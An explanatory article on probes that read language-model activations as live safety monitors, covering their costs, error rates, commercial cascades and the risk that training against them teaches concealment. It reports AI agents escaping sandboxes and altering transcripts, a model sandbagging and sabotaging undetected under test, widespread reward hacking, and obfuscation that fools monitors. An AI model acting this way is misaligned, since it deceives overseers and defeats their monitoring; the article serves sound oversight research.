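# Risks of using interpretability probes as live control signals in deployed AI systems

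## How a probe works and what changes when its score triggers an action

A probe is a small classifier that uses the internal activity of a large language model to predict a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a reply is dishonest. Researchers first built probes to study models. By 2026 developers had also connected them to products in daily use, where a high score can stop a reply or send a conversation for a further check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their use in Google's Gemini. Acting on a measurement can change what is being measured, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how much that matters for probes.

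### From text to a score

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of processing steps called layers, often several dozen of them. Each layer rewrites the list for every token and mixes in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model computes probabilities for the next token.

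An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. It may have several thousand entries, and a single entry rarely means anything on its own. Together, the activations for all the tokens at a layer contain everything about the text that later layers can use, so it makes sense for a probe to read them.

Write h for an activation. A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

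z = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b the constant. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and z grows as an activation lies further along it. A logistic function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For example, an activation might have only three entries, (0.4, −1.2, 2.0), with weights (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and b = −1. The products are 0.6, −0.6 and 2.0, so z = 1.0 and p is about 0.73. The system acts when p is above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 it acts on this token, and with 0.9 it does nothing. p can be treated as the probability that the text is harmful only if someone has checked it against actual frequencies.

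The probe's weights come from labelled examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract information about biological weapons and half harmless. Training runs each prompt through the language model, records the activations, and adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty of −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful example with a low score moves w towards its activation, and a harmless example with a high score moves w away from its activation. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

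Probes are popular largely because they add little computation, since the product has already computed h while writing its reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that, for a model with 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion.

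There is also a scientific reason to keep a probe simple, which Lee and Kondor (2026) set out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. A powerful enough classifier could learn the task by itself, so its success would reveal little about the model underneath. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that Hewitt and Liang tested this by giving probes randomised labels that only memorisation could fit. Linear probes tended to do far better on the real labels than on the random ones, while the gap for non-linear probes tended to be small.

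Belinkov stresses that even a good linear probe shows only a correlation between the model's activations and the property being probed, not whether the model uses that information to produce its output. A filter for harmful requests can work on the correlation alone, but problems arise when someone tries to break it.

### From token scores to one score per exchange

The formula scores each token, but an operator has to decide about a whole request or reply. The operator therefore needs a rule for combining the token scores, and the choice of rule matters. Suppose four tokens have z scores of −3, −2, 4 and −3.

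| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all the token scores | −1.0 |
| Maximum | Highest single token score | 4.0 |
| Moving average | Average each new score half and half with the running value, starting from zero; keep the highest running value | 1.1 |
| Attention weighting | Weighted average, with weights computed from the activations (here 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1) | 2.0 |

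With the cut-off at z = 0, the mean does not flag this text, but the other rules do. The maximum can detect a single alarming token, but a single odd token can also trigger a false alarm. The mean can miss a short harmful passage in a long input.

Attention weighting is meant to learn the compromise. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a second vector that scores each token for relevance. A softmax then converts the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared such rules on conversations that might lead to serious real-world consequences. Attention weighting did best on their development data, with the plain mean close behind. A probe on the last token alone did consistently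 badly, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on context throughout it.

Some systems recompute the score after each token so that they can stop a reply partway through. A single falsely high score could then cut off a good answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues guard against this by training on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens. In use, they replace this with a moving average that requires storing only one number.

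### Evidence for a person, or a trigger for a machine

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a study of image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers and made sure that measuring never influenced the model.

An audit meets that condition. An investigator runs a probe over stored conversations and reads the high-scoring ones alongside any other evidence. The investigator can discount a score that looks wrong, and the error wastes only some reading time.

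A live control signal is a score that automatically changes what a running system does. The system may block a reply, pause until someone approves the next step, or escalate the exchange to a monitor that costs more to run. It may also steer the model's behaviour by changing its activations as it runs. Developers can also include the score in the objective that training optimises. In all these uses, the probe helps control the system as well as measure it, and what it measures can shift for several reasons.

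Users adapt when the system blocks their requests, since they learn which wordings fail and can try others. The harmful requests that get through will tend to be those with low scores, and they will look less and less like the examples in the probe's training set.

If developers retrain the model with the probe's score as part of the training objective, training favours any change that improves the score. The model may stop the unwanted behaviour, or it may continue but represent the behaviour differently in its activations. Retraining for an unrelated purpose can also make the probe less accurate, because its weights w were fitted to the old activations.

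Interventions alter the activations that the probe scores. If a system steers by subtracting c times w from h, where c is positive, the new score is w·(h − cw) + b. This equals z − c‖w‖², where z is the original score and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The score falls by the same amount on every input, whatever happens to the behaviour, so a low score from that probe at that layer afterwards is no evidence that the steering worked. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, for example, reuses the weight vector of its attention probe as the steering direction.

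Economists met this kind of problem long ago. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a pattern in the data is liable to break down as soon as policymakers lean on it "for control purposes". This is Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists four mechanisms behind it, following Manheim and Garrabrant:

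- **Regressional:** the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so hard selection on the proxy partly selects noise. Drafting basketball players on height alone is the standard example.
- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes cases outside the range where the correlation held, as training may do to activations.
- **Causal:** someone moves the proxy by a route that leaves the goal alone, which is the risk in the steering calculation above.
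- **Adversarial:** other parties exploit the proxy for their own ends, as a user does by rewording a harmful request.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency but gives no rate, so nobody can use it to predict whether a particular probe will fail within a week or stay reliable for years. Much of the disagreement over live probes is about how long they will stay reliable.

### Error rates, and why rare harms make them matter

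A live probe can also make mistakes without any adaptation. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful cases it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the miss rate.

Papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing probes because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how a probe will perform at the threshold used in deployment.

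Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe on an AI agent that had just read a tool result containing planted malicious instructions. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent made an unsafe attempt. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases, so zero is a rough estimate, but it is far below what an AUROC of 0.92 suggests. The chance of a false alarm also grows when a system checks repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

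A detector can also have a high AUROC and still fire late. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied replies that collapse into endless repetition. A rule that checked whether a reply had reached its maximum length scored almost perfectly on AUROC, but it fired only when the reply was over, too late to prevent the repetition.

When harmful exchanges are rare, most of the exchanges that even an accurate probe flags can be harmless. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges and 100 of them are harmful. A probe that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 0.5% of the others would flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

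| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 994,900 | about 994,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of about 5,090 flags, or 1.8%, are correct. For at least half the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the probe could flag at most one in about 11,000 harmless exchanges.

If a flag blocks the exchange automatically, the service turns away more than 55 legitimate requests for every harmful one it stops. Kramár and colleagues point out that cyberattack prompts closely resemble ordinary defensive security work, so people who do that work could expect more than their share of refusals. When choosing a threshold, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

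Escalating the probe's flags to a second monitor makes the final flags more accurate. The probe has cut a million exchanges to about 5,090, few enough for a second monitor that uses much more compute. Suppose this monitor confirms 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and 50 false ones, so about 62% of the final flags are right, and most of the 5,000 users whom the probe wrongly flagged never notice anything. The results would be worse if the two monitors had similar blind spots. The second monitor also cannot catch the 10 harmful exchanges that the probe missed, because it never receives them.

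A probe that is too inaccurate to block requests can therefore still be useful as a first filter. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. They judged that too weak where false positives directly affect users, but thought higher false positive rates were acceptable where a flag only prompts further analysis. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the *Constitutional Classifiers++* system on production traffic without letting it act, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system marked 0.05% for refusal. If the system had refused every exchange the probe escalated, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

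There are three positions on how to use probes. Some developers, including those behind the Gemini probes, act on scores in live systems because they think a fallible signal that takes little compute is worth having when stronger checks back it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Byrnes (2026) in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, oppose optimising a model against probes, because this also favours bad reasoning that the probes miss. Others would consider training on a probe under certain conditions. Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, worries less about a frozen probe than about one that developers keep refitting. Byrnes defends research on designs in which the training signal cannot directly change the activations that the probe reads.

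## The case for acting on probe scores in live systems

Developers who run probes on live traffic have two arguments for doing so. The first is that a probe can do much of the work of a far larger monitor with almost no extra computation. The second is that a model's activations may carry information about what it is doing that never appears in its written output. The evidence for the first argument is much better.

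Monitoring a language model with a probe avoids most of the expense of having a second model read everything the first reads and writes, because the probe reuses the monitored model's activations. Kramár and colleagues point out that a second model could double the cost of a service if it is about as capable as the first. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company accepts this kind of expense, monitoring all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves software tools, "with significant compute cost".

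A probe's score is also available early enough to stop a reply partway through or delay an agent's next action. A language-model monitor can also follow a reply as it is generated, but it has to process every token itself, so the probe's advantage here is partly that it needs less compute.

### A probe in front of a language model

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built Constitutional Classifiers++ to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The system covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used one language model to classify prompts and another to classify replies. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that this design added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The reply classifier also did not take the prompt as input, so it could pass a reply that was harmful only given what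 the user had asked.

Cunningham and colleagues fixed this with an exchange classifier, a single language model that reads the reply together with the prompt. It resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce compute, they put a smaller language model in front of it, which passed on about 10% of traffic. This helped a great deal, but the smaller model still had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. In the final system, a linear probe does the screening instead.

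The final version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model processes an exchange, the probe keeps a running score. While the score stays below a threshold, the reply continues and no other classifier examines it. If the score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, which reads the text and produces its own score. The system then combines the two:

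z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Suppose a chemistry student's question gets 1.0 from the probe, enough for escalation, and −3.0 from the text classifier. The combined score is −0.8, which is below the final cut-off of zero, so the reply goes ahead. If the text classifier had given 2.0, the combined score would be 1.45 and the system would refuse. It would also refuse if the probe had given 4.0 and the text classifier still gave −3.0, because the combined score would be 0.85. The probe therefore influences the final decision as well as the escalation, with slightly over half the weight in the combined score.

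Training a probe to work partway through a reply raises a difficulty, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two replies may open with the same harmless paragraph of chemistry, and only one may go on to dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would pull the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by weighting the penalty at each position t:

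w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the smoothed score at position t, the sum runs over all positions s, and τ controls how far the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The researchers set τ to 1. With scores of −2, −1 and 3, the last position carries about 98% of the weight. A low score on the innocent opening of a harmful exchange therefore adds almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, nearly all of the penalty comes from the spike in the score that could have cut off a good reply.

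The researchers tested a probe of this kind, which reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, a lower rate than against the smaller of the two language-model classifiers and almost as low as against the Haiku one. The attacks were fixed, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests on its own.

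The complete system's flag rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, the trial on production traffic in which it could not act, which ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system's computing cost was about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues compare all four designs:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous version | Production traffic refused or flagged |
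|---|---|---|
| Previous version: separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 40-fold saving is relative to the design that uses the most compute. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the previous version and about eightfold relative to the two language models in sequence. The eightfold saving comes from removing the small language model, which cuts compute by 77%, from 27.8 to about 6.4, and from escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which cuts it further to about 3.5.

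Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but in their own comparison the previous version refused only 0.073%, and both later designs without a probe flagged less traffic than the one with it. The probe greatly reduced computation while the flag rate stayed low. Red-teamers also found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the final system than in the others. The 0.05% includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is an upper limit on the share of exchanges the system would wrongly refuse, but it doesn't show how many flags were correct.

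### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues, whose experiments informed that decision, tested how well probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when those models were told to classify the same prompts, and better than the small Flash Lite. The probes did this at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

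That figure and Anthropic's 40-fold saving measure different things. Google's figure compares a probe alone with a language model alone, while Anthropic's covers a whole system, where occasional calls to a language model account for nearly all the cost. Google's own cascade is the closer comparison, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of Flash's cost.

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's sets two thresholds on the probe's score. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the rest to the language model. When it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, its error rate was lower than that of either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe therefore makes most decisions unaided, including some of the decisions to flag. This works well if the probe's mistakes fall mostly between the thresholds, but the language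 model has no chance to correct mistakes outside that range. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

### Whether activations reveal more than the text

Even if all of this is true, a probe might only be a way of extracting information from the prompt with little compute. That would not be a serious objection to a misuse filter, since the evidence of misuse is usually in the text and the operator wants to detect it efficiently. But the visibility argument requires the activations to provide information that text monitors lack.

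*Constitutional Classifiers++* contains some evidence that a probe adds something to a language-model classifier that a second language model does not. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked the same red-team exchanges, and the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than a second language model's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two language models' scores brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe added more even though all three classifiers learned from the same kind of data, but it may still be drawing on evidence in the text and making different mistakes about it.

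Goodfire, which sells interpretability software under the name Silico, makes a bolder claim in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). A model reward hacks when it satisfies the measure of success for a task without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding agent might find the answer key or exploit a bug in the grading program. The researchers ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs.

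They found the direction for their probe by a method called difference-in-means. In general, this means averaging the activations over examples that show a behaviour, averaging them over examples that do not, and subtracting:

w = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

The examples here were simple synthetic code. To learn what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only when running a speed test. Another described a machine-learning system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image.

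These passages are good evidence that the direction responds to cheating as a subject, but weaker evidence for the word "know" in Goodfire's title, because a model can process text about rigged tests without registering that its own next step is a cheat. Goodfire also reports, more importantly, that the probes caught reward hacking that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and that the probes worked on data quite unlike their training data. This is plausible because one of the hacks was copying a solution from memory when the task was to work it out, and a model can do that without writing that down.

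Goodfire suggests pausing a run when the probe detects a hack in progress. A flag is much more likely to be correct here than it is for rare misuse. Suppose half of all runs contain reward hacking, and a probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 95% of its flags would be correct, compared with 1.8% in the earlier example where one exchange in 10,000 was harmful. But the probe would pause nearly half of all runs, which few developers would tolerate for long. Goodfire also proposes using the flags to find faulty test environments and impossible tasks and repair them before training continues, which looks more practical.

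Goodfire's rates also depend on a broad description of reward hacking. It includes models recognising that they are in an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, both of which an honest programmer might do.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in its claims about performance and cost. It calls using a second language model to judge agents "slow and prohibitively expensive", and presents its probes as the alternative that can run in real time. Large developers take the company seriously. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic and reports that it had several conversations with OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, in the summer of 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed Goodfire among four outside organisations that would evaluate its models'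 alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This interest is evidence of demand for such tools, but someone else still needs to repeat the experiment.

### Why the case grew more urgent in 2026

Developers had less need to probe a model's activations while they could read its reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can search those steps for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommended investing in this kind of monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. OpenAI later still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", with a similar warning about the future.

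OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The decline also affected monitors that read the full context, for most output lengths. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

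OpenAI noted that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring. The researchers saw no sign that the model could hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be limited mainly to tasks that need little written reasoning. Astra also behaved better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it needed ways to check alignment beyond monitoring the chain of thought.

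Astra makes some use of a looped design, in which a model passes its activations through the same layers more than once before producing the next token. This lets the model do more of its work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about the effect on Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until their models' reasoning was completely opaque.

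Anthropic has seen a similar change in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a complete, long-term account of how neural networks work. By December 2026 it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and Lindsey cites declining monitorability as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

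A model that works something out without writing it down still has to do that work in its activations, which is the reason for monitoring them. OpenAI was also investigating activation monitoring as an alternative, according to the Astra documentation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Mowshowitz himself thinks OpenAI has no promising backup plan if chain-of-thought monitoring fails.

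One well-known incident supports this argument less than it might seem to. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) describes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had researched ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry sees this as a reason to read activations instead of relying on a model's own account. But OpenAI stated that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, so switching on that monitor would apparently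 have given enough warning.

### Whether low cost and need are evidence of reliability

Needing little compute does not make probes more accurate, and neither does the decline of another kind of monitor. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses probes that detected signs of risky actions by agents before the agents took them. It raises the possibility that such probes partly recover evidence already in the text, and leaves open whether they can catch failures that existing monitors miss.

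The case for probes is good in misuse filters, where a probe that is unreliable by itself can still help the whole system stop more attacks for the same money, or as many for less. Anthropic has tested this directly, at least on stored attacks, and the result would hold even if the probe only detected information already in the prompt.

The answer is much less convincing for detecting a model that conceals what it is doing. Cunningham and colleagues could take their training labels from a language model that read the text, but nobody can label concealed misbehaviour that way because the text doesn't show it. Goodfire instead trained on artificial examples and hoped that the direction would carry over to real ones. Its report that this worked is encouraging but comes from one company. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote, in a passage that Henry quotes, that most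 existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", referring to large models acting as agents over long stretches of reasoning.

Evaluations like OpenAI's could test probes more fairly. When researchers instruct a model to underperform or sabotage a task, they know how its behavior should be labeled, whatever the model writes. They could take the cases that text monitors missed and measure how many a probe catches at a fixed false positive rate. A good result would leave some doubt, because a model told to deceive may have different activations from one that deceives unprompted. But it would be far better evidence that probes work than the need for a new monitor is.

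Developers can also gather evidence from real traffic before they let a probe act. Shadow running, which Anthropic did for a month, costs little and causes no refusals, but it cannot show how users will behave once refusals begin.

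## The case for keeping probes out of anything a model is optimised against

The main argument against using probes as control signals concerns training that pushes a probe's score down. Users who run into a live probe can only change their wording, but training can change the model itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, summarised the argument in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He warned that a developer who optimises a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts will get some thoughts that are better aligned and others that are merely harder to detect.

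In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the warning into a rule and called breaking it "the most forbidden technique". In his version, which Byrnes quotes along with Yudkowsky's, an AI produces an output X by some method M, and developers use a technique T to study M. They may train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to find out whether the model is misbehaving. T could be a probe or a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought.

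### Why a lower score can mean better hiding

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training makes the best-rewarded kinds of attempt more frequent. The agent earns 1 when its program passes the tests. Some attempts pass by cheating, so the developer subtracts a penalty in proportion to the score p of a probe for cheating:

reward = task reward − λp

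Here λ sets the size of the penalty. With made-up numbers, the agent's options might look like this:

| Behaviour | Average task reward | Probe score | Reward with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cheating that the probe detects | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Cheating that the probe misses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The penalty makes detectable cheating the worst option, as the developer hoped. If the agent never finds a way to cheat undetectably, the penalty works and honest work is the best option. But if it does, undetectable cheating beats honest work by 0.5. A larger λ does not help, because honest work and undetectable cheating have the same probe score and so lose the same amount.

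Training against a probe favours obfuscation, which is a change in a model's activations or outputs that lowers a monitor's score while the unwanted behaviour continues. Better behaviour also lowers the score, so the score cannot be used to distinguish the two. A low score was evidence of honest work before training, but afterwards the agent that overseers most want to catch, one that has learnt to obfuscate, scores as low as an honest one. Overseers may also be less able to rely on other kinds of monitoring. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable.

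How easily training finds the obfuscated version depends partly on how the developer applies the penalty. For a linear probe, the derivative of the score p with respect to the activation h is p(1 − p)w. If the developer passes that derivative back into the model, training can lower the score directly by moving the activation against w, whether or not the agent stops cheating. If the score enters only through the reward, the agent must first happen to cheat in a way that scores low, and training then makes that way of cheating more common. Byrnes concedes that this second process could affect even the designs he defends, which only prevent the derivative from being passed back.

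The economics paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) formalises the argument. It models an agent that chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to put into hiding it. Stronger auditing deters some violations, but agents that still break the rule hide it better, so the share of violators that auditors catch can fall. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than the violation is worth, no combination of penalty and audit frequency will deter every type of agent. Rare audits are enough if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be as large as necessary.

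They apply the model to the break-in at Hugging Face. Many of the OpenAI agents already had the answers they needed, but a published description of the test led them to expect a check on how they had obtained them. They kept attacking other systems to look for ways to defeat that check. OpenAI's grader made no such check. So expecting oversight can lead an agent to conceal what it did, without further training. But an agent can edit a command log much more easily than its own activations, so the incident is little help in judging how well a probe's evidence would survive.

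Experiments on training against probes have begun to address that question. The argument itself gives only the direction of the effect. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he expected part of the pressure to produce better-aligned thoughts. Mowshowitz goes further and warns developers that they "will rapidly lose" their ability to know what is going on. The speed doesn't follow from the steps above, because it depends on how often obfuscation turns up and how strongly training rewards it compared with behaving properly. Byrnes nevertheless calls the argument "100% right" for straightforward training of language models. He makes an exception for interpretability so thorough that no bad thought could go undetected, but considers that a long shot.

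### How a deployed monitor can turn into a training signal

A probe that blocks replies from a finished model puts no optimisation pressure on that model, because nothing updates its weights. The argument therefore does not rule out live probes as such. But developers build new models partly from the records of old ones, and those records can include a probe's decisions.

There is good evidence that one model's habits can reach the next through data, most obviously through reused conversations. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that model-generated data can increase a model's control over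 its chain of thought.

This account of the role probes might play is an inference. If a developer deletes every conversation a probe flags before training the next model, any misconduct left in the data is the kind the probe misses, and the next model learns from it. Rewriting the flagged replies has a similar weakness, since it corrects only the misconduct the probe already detects. Using flagged conversations to refit the probe is safer in this respect because it doesn't change the model.

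A probe can also cut short a training episode, which is one attempt at one task. If an attempt would earn a reward of 1, but the probe stops it with probability q before it earns anything, the expected reward is 1 − q. Cheating that the probe stops 90% of the time then earns an average of 0.1, while cheating that it stops 10% of the time earns 0.9. Stopping the episode therefore acts as a penalty, even if the reward function doesn't include one. Discarding stopped episodes instead of scoring them as zero weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, because training still reinforces the cheating that the probe misses, and detectable cheating becomes rarer by comparison.

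This could happen by accident if engineers copied a product's safeguards into the environment where its successor trains. That is also an inference, but Goodfire's proposal to pause runs would do something similar on purpose. The company hopes such measures could prevent models from learning to reward hack. If a paused run ends without a reward, this in effect penalises the agent for a high probe score. The pressure on the probe is much weaker if a person inspects the task and repairs it.

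Choosing between versions of a model can also optimise it against a probe. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and pick among them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training and deployment among the company's measures of alignment, and any developer would find it hard to ignore such a measure when deciding which version to release. Developers may therefore pick the checkpoint that triggers the fewest probe alarms, but this is only an inference. In a discussion of a post on Redwood Research's blog, the post's writer suggested selecting deliberately, by trying several plausible ways of removing misalignment and keeping those that score best on the detector. The writer expected this to work better than training against the detector directly, but accepted that it would make the detector less reliable, "potentially much less".

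### What selection uses up

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 20 misbehave. The probe detects 15 of the 20 and, for simplicity, raises no false alarms. The developer discards those 15, which leaves 5 misbehaving models among 85. Selection has therefore reduced the share of misbehaving models from 20% to about 6%.

The probe, however, detects none of the 5 bad models, because the developer kept only models that had not set it off. Running it again would clear all 85 models and add no information. The share of bad models would still be about 6%, but someone who forgot about the selection might put it at about 1.5%, reasoning that a probe with a 75% detection rate had just found nothing.

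The mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Selection has not made the 5 models that the probe missed any worse, and a detector that played no part in the selection might still catch them. Repeated rounds are more worrying. If the developer builds the next 100 candidates from the survivors, the new models may inherit whatever hid the old ones' misconduct, and the probe would then catch fewer than 15 of every 20 that misbehave.

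Mowshowitz describes the "bits of optimization pressure" that come from a technique like this as precious. When a probe is used to select models, the number of bits used is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the number kept. Keeping 85 models out of 100 uses log₂(100/85), or about 0.23 bits, while picking one out of 100 uses about 6.6. Including the probe's score in the reward applies fresh pressure in every episode, and a large training run may have millions of episodes. Choosing a checkpoint once and training on the score both break Mowshowitz's rule, but training on the score applies far more pressure.

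### OpenAI's attempt to keep monitoring and rewards apart

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with activation probes as its lowest layer. The higher layers are, in order, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and human responders. OpenAI's stated policy is not to feed monitoring results directly into the rewards of individual training samples.

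This rules out the penalty in the coding example. It allows slower, less direct uses, such as changing a training task after monitors find agents cheating on it, or choosing between two finished versions of a model. Those uses put much less pressure on the probe, but the selection example shows that there is still some.

Such a policy can be hard to follow. OpenAI has a similar rule against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and has disclosed breaking it by accident. Some of its graders, which are language models that score a model's attempts, had access to the reasoning of the models in training. These models included several Instant models and GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which OpenAI used the affected grader on 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to scan its earlier training runs. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic made the same mistake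 in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

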